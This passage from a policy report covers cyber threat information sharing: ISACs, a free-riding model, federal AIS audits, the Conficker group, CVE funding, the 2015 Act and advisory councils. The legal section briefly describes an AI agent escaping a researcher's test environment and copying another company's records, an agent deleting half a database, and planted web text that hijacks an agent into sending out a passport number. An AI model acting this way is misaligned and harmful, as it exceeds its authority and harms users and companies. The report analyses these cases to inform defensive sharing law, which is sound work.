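The warning also needs a format that other companies' software can read. STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression) is a language for describing threats, and TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information) is a protocol for sending those descriptions from one organisation to another. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began developing them in 2012. It handed them over in 2015 to OASIS, the standards organisation that now also hosts the Coalition for Secure AI. The department's Office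 of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, gives this history in DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020). Simplified, one part of the airline's warning might look like this:

```
type:         indicator
name:         fake airline staff login page
pattern:      any request to the fake page's domain
valid from:   Monday, 09:40
valid until:  two weeks later
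confidence:   85 out of 100
marking:      TLP:AMBER
description:  arrives by e-mail as a notice about shift changes;
              steals passwords, then installs a program
```

Analysts at the ISAC check the warning before sending it on. The server's address might belong to a cloud company that also hosts thousands of harmless websites, and members that blocked the address would lose access to them all. The analysts therefore remove the address and keep the other two indicators. They also note that a second member has reported the same e-mail.

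Members' security software can load the indicators and block the fake page within minutes. Staff can also search their old logs for the indicators. One airline finds that an employee opened the page on Saturday. It resets her password and tells the ISAC, and everyone learns that the attack began two days earlier than they thought. The ISAC may pass the warning to the government without naming the airline that sent it.

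### Who pays and what government contributes

Most ISACs are non-profits that charge their members fees, which often rise with company size. Government contributes its own warnings and sometimes money. It also gives some company employees security clearances so they can read classified threat intelligence. CISA had 1,991 such clearances in force in 2024, according to DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). People without a clearance receive a declassified version, which may omit the evidence behind the warning, so they may learn that an address is dangerous but not why.

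The Multi-State ISAC, which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments, depended much more on federal support. The non-profit Center for Internet Security runs it, and membership was once free. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that CISA ended its agreement with the Center in 2025 and now offers local governments grants, free tools and direct help instead. The ISAC has charged for membership since 23 June 2025, according to a notice in the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Quarterly Summer 2026* (2026).

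The Center for Internet Security, which has an interest in its own funding, warned that the cuts would leave local governments vulnerable to foreign attackers. Still, in a 2024 survey that Fox-Sowell cites, 80% of local governments that responded had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A manager at the center said that a city or county may have only one person for IT or security. Such a government has the most to gain from outside analysts but may find a fee hardest to justify. If it leaves, the other members also lose warnings of attacks that it might have noticed first.

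Large companies can respond to weaker federal support by organising themselves, but a county with one IT employee cannot. In February 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure to coordinate their defences and plan for a major crisis. Geller (2026), in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*, attributes this partly to a loss of faith in the government's willingness and ability to help.

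### Why companies hold back

A warning sent through an ISAC mostly helps members other than the sender, so each member has a reason to use the others' warnings and send none.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, analysed this problem with a model of two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security (*x*) and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share (*θ*, between 0 and 1). Firm 1's chance of a breach, *P*₁, falls as it spends more and as firm 2 shares more. If a breach would cost firm 1 an amount *L*₁, the firm chooses its spending to minimise its expected loss plus what it spends:

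*P*₁(*x*₁, *θ*₂*x*₂) × *L*₁ + *x*₁

The simplest version of the model assumes that a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. If two firms would each spend $100 alone, but must share half of what they learn, each can stay as safe as before by spending about $67, because it gets about $33 worth of protection from the other.

Sharing does not always make firms safer, because they may cut their own security spending too much. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm's chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194% after its partner starts sharing. The firm still gains, because it saves more on security than it loses from the added risk.

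The gains disappear when each firm can choose how much to share. This happens even though sharing is free in the model and neither firm profits from the other's misfortunes. If firm 1 shares more, firm 2 can spend less on security. Firm 2 then has less knowledge to share in return, which leaves firm 1 worse off than if it had shared nothing. The same is true for firm 2, so the only stable outcome is that neither firm shares anything.

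Gordon and colleagues show that the right payments could solve the problem. The sharing organisation would charge each firm for the other's losses and refund a fixed sum, so each firm would gain by reducing their combined losses. To set the payments, the organisation would have to know every member's defences and possible losses, which no real ISAC does. Gordon and colleagues also suggest regulation, subsidised insurance and subsidies tied to how much a member shares, all with better auditing of what members report.

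An ISAC could also refuse to send warnings to members that send none. In an example with invented numbers, twenty firms belong to an ISAC, and each gains 1,000 from every warning another member sends. Preparing a warning costs the sender 5,000 in staff time. Each warning is therefore worth 19,000 to the other firms, but the sender loses 5,000.

Now suppose 19 firms each send one warning a year and the last firm is deciding whether to do the same. The table gives that firm's result for the year.

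| Rules | If it sends a warning | If it sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Every member receives warnings | 19,000 − 5,000 = 14,000 | 19,000 |
| Only senders receive warnings | 19,000 − 5,000 = 14,000 | 0 |
| Only senders receive warnings, and each warning carries an expected legal cost of 20,000 | 19,000 − 25,000 = −6,000 | 0 |

Under the first rule, every firm does better by staying silent, so the warnings stop. The second rule gives firms a reason to send them.

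The third row adds legal risk. A 1% chance that a warning leads to a claim of 2 million has an expected cost of 20,000. The firm would now lose 6,000 by taking part, so it leaves, even though the ISAC would stop sending it warnings. The other firms have the same reason to leave. A law that brought the expected legal cost below 14,000 would make membership worthwhile again, which is the economic case for the 2015 Act. In this example, the firms need both legal protection and the cutoff rule, because protection alone would restore the conditions in the first row, where each firm does best by staying silent.

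The rule has drawbacks that the numbers don't measure. A firm could qualify by sending worthless warnings, so someone has to judge their quality. A small town may have nothing to send. An ISAC could let small members contribute in other ways, for example by confirming that they had seen an attack someone else reported.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) service is a large test of information sharing with legal protection but no duty to contribute. DHS launched the free service in 2016, and CISA now runs it. AIS passes threat indicators among federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign partners. Organisations sign an agreement and connect their software to receive indicators, and they may send some in return. Software flags possible personal information in submissions, and an analyst removes anything not directly related to the threat.

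The DHS inspector general has audited the service every two years. The participant figures come from the 2025 audit, as do the indicator figures from 2017 on. The 2016 indicator figure comes from the 2020 audit.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | nearly 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1,732,389 |
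| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10,281,582 |

Few participants contributed, as the free-riding model would predict. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and 9 of 252 did in 2018.

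The number of indicators shared depended on a handful of contributors. In 2022, a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that sharing fell 93% between 2020 and 2022. The number recovered in 2024, mainly because one security company joined in March. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. By then, the number of participants had fallen 65% from its peak.

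The totals for 2017 and 2018 count many indicators twice, because CISA sent the same ones to companies and to federal agencies. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not confirm the numbers for 2019 and 2020. CISA had lost its own reporting tool in 2018 because of staff shortages and had to ask a contractor to query the database.

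Participants complained more about the quality of the indicators than the quantity. Auditors consulted 17 participants for the 2020 report. Eleven said the indicators lacked the context participants needed to decide what to do, and five called the service effective or helpful. Two years later, participants said some indicators flagged harmless addresses as dangerous. A company that blocks a harmless address disrupts its own business and has reason to distrust later warnings. CISA responded by improving its list of addresses known to be safe, and in March 2022 it introduced a new version of the service with more room for context and a score showing how well other sources supported an indicator.

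CISA also assigned few staff to the service. In 2017 and 2018 nobody worked on it full-time, and the share of working time its manager spent on it fell from 50% to 20%. Smaller agencies and companies often lacked the staff to convert written reports into STIX. They could have e-mailed the reports instead, but the system was designed for automated sharing.

In the next audit, in 2024, the inspector general criticised CISA for the decline in participation, and CISA promised to revive the service, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. In 2025, CISA put the running cost at about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant. The per-participant figure overstates the cost per user, because ISACs and security companies pass the indicators on to their own members and customers. The 10 participants interviewed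 for the 2025 audit found the service useful, but the auditors had approached 135, and all 10 were private organisations.

None of these figures measures how many attacks the warnings prevented. The 2022 audit gives one example of a concrete benefit. After attackers hid malicious code in SolarWinds software, which many agencies and companies used, shared indicators helped CISA and a US military cyber unit analyse the malware and trace its origin.

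There is even less evidence about the ISACs, which are private and outside the inspector general's remit. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. That survey is too old to describe ISACs today. Gordon and colleagues also complained that most of the evidence was anecdotal, and called for rigorous studies of how much members share and why.

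### The Conficker Working Group

Sharing worked much better against Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that appeared in November 2008. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed a few weeks earlier, but many people had not installed the fix. The worm infected millions of computers and could have combined them into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one person.

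Each day, early versions of the worm generated the same list of 250 random-looking domain names on every infected computer, and the computers tried to contact them. The worm's author could send the computers new instructions by registering just one of those names and posting the instructions there. Defenders who worked out the formula could also calculate the names in advance, but they had to block all of them.

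Microsoft, antivirus companies, university researchers and domain registries formed the Conficker Working Group in early 2009 to counter the Conficker worm. The group had more than 30 member organisations, including the FBI and DHS, according to Route Fifty (2011). Members registered or blocked the worm's domain names before its author could use them. They directed many of the names to "sinkholes", servers that recorded which computers made contact, so the group could measure how far the worm had spread.

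The author responded with a version that would generate 50,000 names a day from 1 April 2009, spread across more than a hundred countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to prepare. It sent each country's registry a briefing on the threat and what to do about it. ICANN helped reach the registries and waived its fees. By 1 April, the group had blocked every name on the list.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which DHS commissioned, draws lessons from interviews with 15 members of the group. Nearly all of them thought the group had stopped Conficker's author from taking control of the botnet. They were judging their own work, and core members also reviewed the draft, but the study describes the group's failures at length. In March, volunteers missed a few domain names, which let the author update nearly a million computers. In April, the author used direct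 connections between infected computers, which blocking domains could not stop, to send some of them another version that installed fake security software. At least five million computers were still infected when the study appeared, and investigators had not identified the author.

The group was better at blocking domain names than at cleaning computers because blocking required far fewer people to act. A few hundred registries and researchers could block the names, but cleaning the computers would have required help from internet providers and millions of owners, many of whom ran unlicensed copies of Windows that could not get the fix.

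Trust made quick action possible. Many of the core members had fought earlier attacks together, and ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* also calls trust critical. But because the group relied on people its members already knew, it left out others who could have helped. One researcher joined late because "nobody invited us". Hundreds of newcomers arrived in March, which extended the group's reach but weakened trust somewhat. The group split into smaller teams for separate tasks. Most members praised this arrangement, although the teams did not always keep each other informed. Georgia Tech, a university, held the sinkhole data under agreed rules so that no security company could use it to find customers before its competitors did.

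Government contributed little to the operation. Members said they passed information to US officials and got little back, except through personal contacts. One described the government's role as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That was slightly unfair, because federal money had paid for some of the research on how the worm worked, and other members found the police cooperative. Members disagreed about whether more government involvement would have helped.

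The volunteers also became exhausted. They had expected a short campaign, but they were still blocking names in 2010, and some national registries had said they would stop. The study recommends a paid staff of two or three for such groups, formal channels for alerting the government, and rules on data use from the start.

### The catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has lasted much longer. It gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number, such as CVE-2024-43573 for one in a Microsoft product. With this number, a software company, an ISAC and a hospital's IT department can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The hospital's software can also use it to check which machines still need the fix.

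Government and private organisations share the work. CISA pays for the programme, and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs it. Many software companies assign numbers to flaws in their own products. They have an incentive to do this because customers who can identify a flaw are more likely to install the fix. A hospital can use the catalogue without telling anyone it was attacked.

Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) calls CVE the de facto global standard of the past 25 years, but the program depended on one contract. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its federal funding would run out the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) published MITRE's letter and noted that researchers report tens of thousands of flaws a year. Hours before the deadline, CISA used an option in the contract,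 worth $57.8 million, to extend it for 11 months, until 16 March 2026. According to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, the agency did not answer questions about what would happen next.

Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025) reports that some of the programme's board members responded by launching the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to keep the catalogue stable and independent. The immediate danger passed in January 2026, when the board heard that funding would continue beyond March.

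Members of Congress then sought a more permanent solution. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. A statute would make it harder for the agency to let the programme lapse through neglect. But *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported officials' warnings that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting. Congress could address both concerns by requiring CISA to keep the catalogue running while leaving its technical rules to the programme's board.

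The programme also has to cope with a surge in the number of flaws. CISA published a plan for better data in September, but Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts were sceptical. They pointed out that the plan did not deal with the identifiers for affected software. A flaw's number is of little use to a company that cannot tell whether the flaw affects its version of a product. The experts also pointed out that CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress.

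### What went with success

These few cases differ in too many ways to establish why one arrangement works and another fails. Still, the Conficker group and CVE share some features that Automated Indicator Sharing lacked.

In both, recipients knew what to do with the information. A registry blocked a name on the list, and an IT department installed the fix for a numbered flaw. Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing often received an address with no explanation and had to find out whether it mattered. They needed fewer indicators with more explanation, which analysts take time to write. However, it was far easier for CISA to report that it was sharing more indicators than that the indicators were becoming more useful.

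The main contributors also had their own reasons to take part. Microsoft wanted to protect its customers, registries wanted to keep criminals from exploiting their domains, and software companies wanted people to install their fixes. A victim of a cyberattack has much less to gain from telling others. An arrangement that relies on victims therefore has to offer them something in return, such as useful warnings that only contributors receive, or at least make reporting easy and safe. Small organisations would find reporting easier if they could send a plain e-mail and have paid analysts convert it to STIX.

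Automated Indicator Sharing had legal protection and a working technical system from the beginning, yet 99% of participants still shared nothing in 2017. The Conficker volunteers started without a formal organisation or a ready-made system, but they knew each other and faced an urgent threat. Urgency fades, however, and personal trust is hard to extend to thousands of organisations. A permanent arrangement could share sensitive details in small groups and send a simpler warning to everyone else, which the Traffic Light Protocol already makes possible.

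Government money helped most when it paid for routine work that no company wanted to fund alone, such as maintaining the CVE catalogue or serving small towns. But relying on that money also created a single point of failure. CVE came within hours of losing its funding, and the Multi-State ISAC had to start charging governments that had joined for free. Having several funders, or a contract that requires a year's notice before support ends, would give such a programme time to find other money.

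## Legal protection for companies that share information

When the airline in the earlier example warned its ISAC about a fake login page, it also gave its competitors written evidence that attackers had fooled its staff, so a cautious lawyer might have advised it to keep quiet. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act) protects American companies that share such warnings. But its definitions fit some problems with AI agents much better than others, and since September 2025 the Act has depended on short extensions.

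### What a company risks by sharing

The most obvious risk of sharing information is a lawsuit. If the airline's warning had included the address of a cloud server that also hosted harmless websites, and other airlines had blocked that address, the owners of those sites could have sued for lost business. Passengers suing over the break-in might also use the warning to show what the airline knew and when.

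Airlines compete with each other, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. If an ISAC's members discussed a software supplier's weaknesses and then all stopped buying from it, the supplier might call that a boycott.

A warning that reaches a government agency can become a public record. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, and states have similar laws, so a journalist or a rival might obtain the warning. If an airline warns that two employees typed their passwords into a fake page, its regulator might also read the warning and ask why they did.

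Privacy laws or the airline's own promises to customers may also forbid it to share personal data. Its e-mails and server logs can contain names and private messages.

### How the 2015 Act answers each risk

The central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, allows a company to share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides privacy statutes that would otherwise forbid the disclosure.

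An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify something on a fixed list. The current list, available on the government's publishing site, govinfo, includes malicious reconnaissance (such as probing a network for weaknesses), ways of defeating a security control, security vulnerabilities, tricks that make a legitimate user let an attacker in, and the harm an incident causes. A defensive measure is a way to detect, prevent or limit a threat, such as a rule that blocks the fake login page. The airline's warning easily fits these definitions, but the Act doesn't protect a general complaint about a supplier because it falls outside them.

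The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss any claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. Passengers could still sue the airline for poor security, because the protection covers only the sharing. To keep this protection, a company that sends an indicator to the federal government electronically must generally use the system that DHS runs, with exceptions for follow-up messages and messages to the company's own regulator. An airline that e-mailed only the FBI might lose its protection.

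The Act creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning. If it had required companies to act on warnings, a small airline without the staff to read every message might have preferred to receive none.

Companies may exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, and help each other prevent, investigate or limit a threat, without violating antitrust law. Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of customer lists remain illegal. For example, an ISAC's members can tell each other which of a supplier's products has a flaw, but they cannot agree to punish the supplier.

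Indicators that companies give the federal government are exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws, and officials have no discretion to release them. Under the U.S. Code, a company also keeps any trade-secret protection or legal privilege it had before sharing.

Regulators may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement actions, but they may use it when writing new cybersecurity rules. The word "lawful" leaves the airline with some risk, because a regulator could argue that its security was poor enough to break the law. A regulator can also get the same facts through an ordinary investigation.

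In return for these protections, a company must remove certain personal information from an indicator before sharing it. It must take out anything that is not directly related to a threat and that it knows at the time identifies a specific person. It can do this by reviewing the indicator or by using software. The airline would have to remove the names of the two employees. It could leave in the attacker's e-mail address, even if the address contained a name, because it is directly related to the attack.

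Companies must also protect the indicators they hold and obey any lawful limits the sender places on their use. The duty to obey those limits arguably gives some legal force to a Traffic Light Protocol label, which has none by itself.

### Whether agent incidents count

The 2015 Act does not mention AI agents. It uses "agent" to mean a person who acts for an organisation. Applying the Act to AI agents therefore requires interpretation, and a court might not accept the readings offered here.

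In most cases, protection depends on the meaning of "cybersecurity threat". The U.S. Code (2020) defines it as an action on or through a computer system that could lead to an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity (whether records are intact and correct) of the system or the information it handles. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Congress moved the definition to another section of the code in 2022.

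A stolen agent credential is the clearest case. Suppose a thief copies the token that lets the travel company's agent change bookings, then uses it to cancel flights. The thief has no authority to do this, and the cancellations damage the integrity of the airline's records. The travel company could share the method of theft, the thief's network address and the unusual pattern of requests. It would have no reason to include the token itself, which might still work, or the names of the affected travellers.

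The answer is less clear when nobody stole anything. In Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, customers let an agent use their accounts and Amazon objected. A shop that warned other shops about a disguised agent might be describing only a breach of its consumer terms, which the Act excludes.

Hidden instructions that hijack an agent seem to be covered when their purpose is to steal data or take control. If someone hides text on a comparison site instructing the traveller's agent to send her passport number to a stranger, that person is making an unauthorised effort to obtain confidential information. The text and the page's address describe a way to exploit a weakness in the agent, so both should count as indicators. The part of the list about tricking a legitimate user fits less well, because a court might not accept that software is a "user".

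Coverage becomes doubtful if the hidden text only praises one airline so that agents will recommend its flights. The site's owner could argue that this is advertising, which the First Amendment often protects, and that nobody broke into anything. The owner might sue a deployer that warned others about the page.

The Act is hardest to apply to harm that no attacker caused. When the travel company's agent mistakenly booked 6 May, it used a valid login to make a change that the traveller had asked for, so there was no unauthorised effort. The bug, which confuses two date formats, is probably not a vulnerability under the Act either, because it does not help anyone defeat a security control. If the travel company told its rivals about the bug, the Act would probably not protect the company.

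However, the definition does not require a malicious person. It probably covers the agent that escaped from a researcher's test environment and copied records from WorkOS, because WorkOS had not authorised the copying, whatever the researcher intended. The definition is harder to apply when an agent has permission to tidy a database and deletes half of it. Whether the deletion was "unauthorized" depends on what the permission covered, and the company may not know that when it has to decide whether to warn others.

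Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. But he wants Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

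Distillation still involves an attacker, so adding it would not help the travel company. Congress would also have to extend protection to serious malfunctions, since companies that use the same model may repeat each other's mistakes. It would have to limit which errors by agents count, because otherwise companies could exchange a great deal of information about customers and competitors under legal protection.

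### Privacy objections

Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the bill in 2015, partly because they considered its duty to remove personal information weak. The duty covers only information that a company knows to be personal, so a hurried reviewer who fails to recognise a name does not violate it.

Supporters of the Act can reply that a warning is useless if it arrives after the attack, and that a company often cannot tell whether a network address belongs to a person. Automated Indicator Sharing also screens submissions for personal information before passing them on.

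This reply is persuasive for a short technical indicator but much less persuasive for an agent's log, which may contain the traveller's instructions, itinerary and account details. The Act gives the traveller some protection because it covers only information necessary to describe or identify a threat. The travel company could share the hidden text and the page's address, but it would have a weak case for sharing the whole log.

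Critics also object to what the government may do with the information. Under the U.S. Code, indicators that arrive through the DHS system go automatically to the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Officials may use them to defend computers, but also to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, to protect children, and to prosecute identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Companies might therefore give police and intelligence agencies information that those agencies would otherwise need a court's permission to demand.

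In its defence, the Act lets agencies use the information only for the purposes it lists. It also requires limits on how long agencies keep the information, a review of the privacy guidelines at least every two years, and a procedure for notifying Americans whose personal information an agency has wrongly shared. The president may add a second entry point for indicators but cannot choose the Defense Department or the National Security Agency. However, the exemption from FOIA hides the indicators from the public as well as from the company's rivals, so outsiders have trouble checking whether agencies respect these limits.

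The protection from lawsuits also prevents people from suing a company that shares their data by mistake. An airline that knowingly left irrelevant names in a warning would lose its protection because it would not have followed the Act. But a passenger would have to find out that the airline had shared her name and prove what an employee knew at the time.

None of this binds European courts, so an airline with European passengers would also have to justify its sharing under EU data protection law. The preamble to that law recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data where the processing is strictly necessary.

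### The dispute over renewal

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it when the shutdown ended in November and has since extended it through temporary spending bills. If the Act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but they can't be sure that what they share next will be.

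In September 2026 a spending bill moved the Act's expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The next proposed extension came up three days before that deadline, in a House bill that would extend the Act and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Matishak noted that the law had already lapsed "a handful of times" in two years. The House passed the bill on 9 December by 344 votes to 74 (Freking, 2026, *The House passes a short-term government funding bill*). The Senate was still trying to combine its own version with a farm bill and other measures, and had two days left to prevent another lapse.

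A longer renewal has wide support. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for one, and in 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would extend the Act to 2035. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, sponsored two bipartisan bills with the same end date, one of which would have protected companies retroactively for the first lapse.

In November 2026, three dozen business groups urged Congress to renew legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). They wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

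The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He told Roll Call that he would support one only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, for example by sending the FBI to Twitter's headquarters. Paul is angry about CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

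Peters accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency, since people commonly call both CISA. The text of the Act supports Peters. It gives officials no power over what people post, and its definition of a threat excludes protected speech. Whether officials should be free to pressure platforms is a serious question, but Congress could answer it in a separate bill. However, Paul may have more bargaining power while he can hold up a law that many others want.

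Democrats take control of the Senate on 3 January 2027. Matishak reports that Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill, will likely chair the committee next, so Paul's condition may soon matter less.

A ten-year renewal without changes would end the lapses but would not resolve the doubts about agents. Daniel prefers a medium-term renewal that would give Congress time to update the definitions. This seems the better choice for agents, because Congress could amend a ten-year law at any time but would have no deadline for doing so.

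### Whether sharing fell during the lapses

*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials warned that companies would share less if the protections lapsed. There is little evidence on whether companies did share less. Daniel said in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. Members of his alliance joined to exchange warnings, so they are among the companies least likely to stop.

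The inspector general's figures for Automated Indicator Sharing end in 2024, before the first lapse. Newer figures would be hard to interpret because CISA changed at the same time. Daniel said the agency was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding. A fall in the total number of warnings might reflect those cuts rather than companies' legal fears.

A small effect would make sense if companies expected Congress to restore the Act within weeks, since their expected legal costs would barely have risen. It would not show that the Act is unnecessary, because companies might behave very differently if they thought the protection had ended permanently. CISA and the ISACs could provide better evidence by publishing weekly counts of warnings before, during and after each lapse. They would need to count automated feeds separately from reports that employees write, since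 one large feed can hide a change in how other companies share.

### Closed meetings under CIPAC and ANCHOR-CI

Companies and officials also need to discuss matters that do not fit into a threat indicator, such as how airports would cope if a large cloud provider failed. A group that gives a federal agency collective advice normally falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. That law requires open meetings and a balanced membership, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* explains, but few companies would describe their weaknesses at a public meeting.

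DHS therefore set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2006 and exempted it from the advisory committee law, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023). Each of 16 sectors, such as energy and water, had its own council through which companies met officials.

Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, abolished CIPAC in March 2025. FDD, a Washington research institute, reports in *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) that the oil and gas sector then stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections. This is only one case, but it is better evidence than anything from the 2015 Act's lapses that companies respond to a loss of legal protection.

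On 1 July 2026 DHS created a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI).

| | CIPAC (2006–2025) | ANCHOR-CI (from July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the members | Each industry chose its own representatives | CISA's director approves, appoints and removes members; other agencies can recommend them |
| Types of council | Mainly one for each sector | Sector, cross-sector, industry and regional |
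| Meetings | Could be private | Can be private, though some may be open |
| Records | FOIA could still apply | FOIA can still apply |
| Protection from lawsuits | Industry groups say it existed | Industry groups say the founding notice omits it |

FDD sees advantages in giving CISA control over membership. The agency could assemble a council quickly when a new threat appears, and could include companies whose failure would do the most damage. In HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, former CISA official Kelly Rae Murray warns that more federal control could weaken the independence that made the old councils useful for candid discussion. A company might hesitate to criticise CISA in a meeting if CISA's director could remove it from the council. Murray now runs an industry-led group that does similar work, so she has an interest in the outcome. As a remedy, FDD proposes that CISA publish its criteria, explain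 its decisions and let each sector nominate people.

CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion article by another former CISA official, explains that the exemption allowing the private meetings removes the requirements for public notice, balanced membership and public record-keeping. It does not exempt documents from FOIA, so a company that gave the council a paper about its own weaknesses would need another law to keep the paper confidential. The 2015 Act would cover any threat indicators in the paper, and a 2002 law protects some information about critical infrastructure that companies submit voluntarily.

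Observers disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD writes that it does. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that CIPAC protected participants from liability and that the new notice leaves this out. HIPAA Journal, which covers health-privacy law, agrees. The sources may mean different things by "protection". ANCHOR-CI keeps the exemption from the advisory committee law, but that exemption covers rules about public meetings and does not protect participants from lawsuits.

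CIPAC relied on the same kind of exemption, so it is unclear how much protection from lawsuits its members had. Even so, Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had counted on CIPAC's protections when they spoke candidly about vulnerabilities.

The notice also leaves out many of the rules in CIPAC's charter, including those on ethics, record-keeping and membership lists. Murray expects CISA to include them in later bylaws. Those bylaws could state which legal protections apply to each kind of discussion, though only Congress could create a new protection from lawsuits.

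One advantage of the new structure for governing AI agents is that CISA could bring an airline, a bank, a cloud company and an AI developer together in a cross-sector council. Under CIPAC, they would have belonged to different sector councils or to none. AI threats are a possible subject for such a council, according to the CyberScoop article. The council could also discuss agents' mistakes, because its advice doesn't have to be about threat indicators. But if a travel company described its date bug there and someone used that description in a lawsuit, neither the 2015 Act nor ANCHOR-CI's founding notice would protect the company.

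## Sharing information about AI systems and agent incidents

A company that wants to warn others about an AI agent has several channels for doing so, most of which date from 2025 or later. Different organisations built them for different problems. Some carry reports of attacks on AI models and others carry reports of software flaws that AI has found, but none is mainly for reporting agents that go wrong during ordinary work.

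### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" for three activities that need different rules. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop on 14 May, separates them. Sharing is a continuing exchange in which companies, researchers and governments learn from each other. Reporting is formally notifying an authority, within a set time, that a particular kind of incident has happened. Response is stopping an incident and repairing the damage while the incident is still going on.

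The travel company would be sharing information if it told its rivals that its agent had confused two date formats. It would be reporting if it notified a regulator under a law that required notice within three days of stranding a passenger. Pausing the agent and finding the passenger another flight would be incident response.

The slides also warn against mixing these activities. If a message to a sharing group can trigger a legal duty to report, a company's lawyers will advise it to say less. A deadline that leaves no time for analysis produces unreliable reports. A duty to report also does not ensure that the authority has enough staff to act on what it receives. CISA had too few staff to do this for Automated Indicator Sharing, even though that program was voluntary.

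### Who sends what to whom

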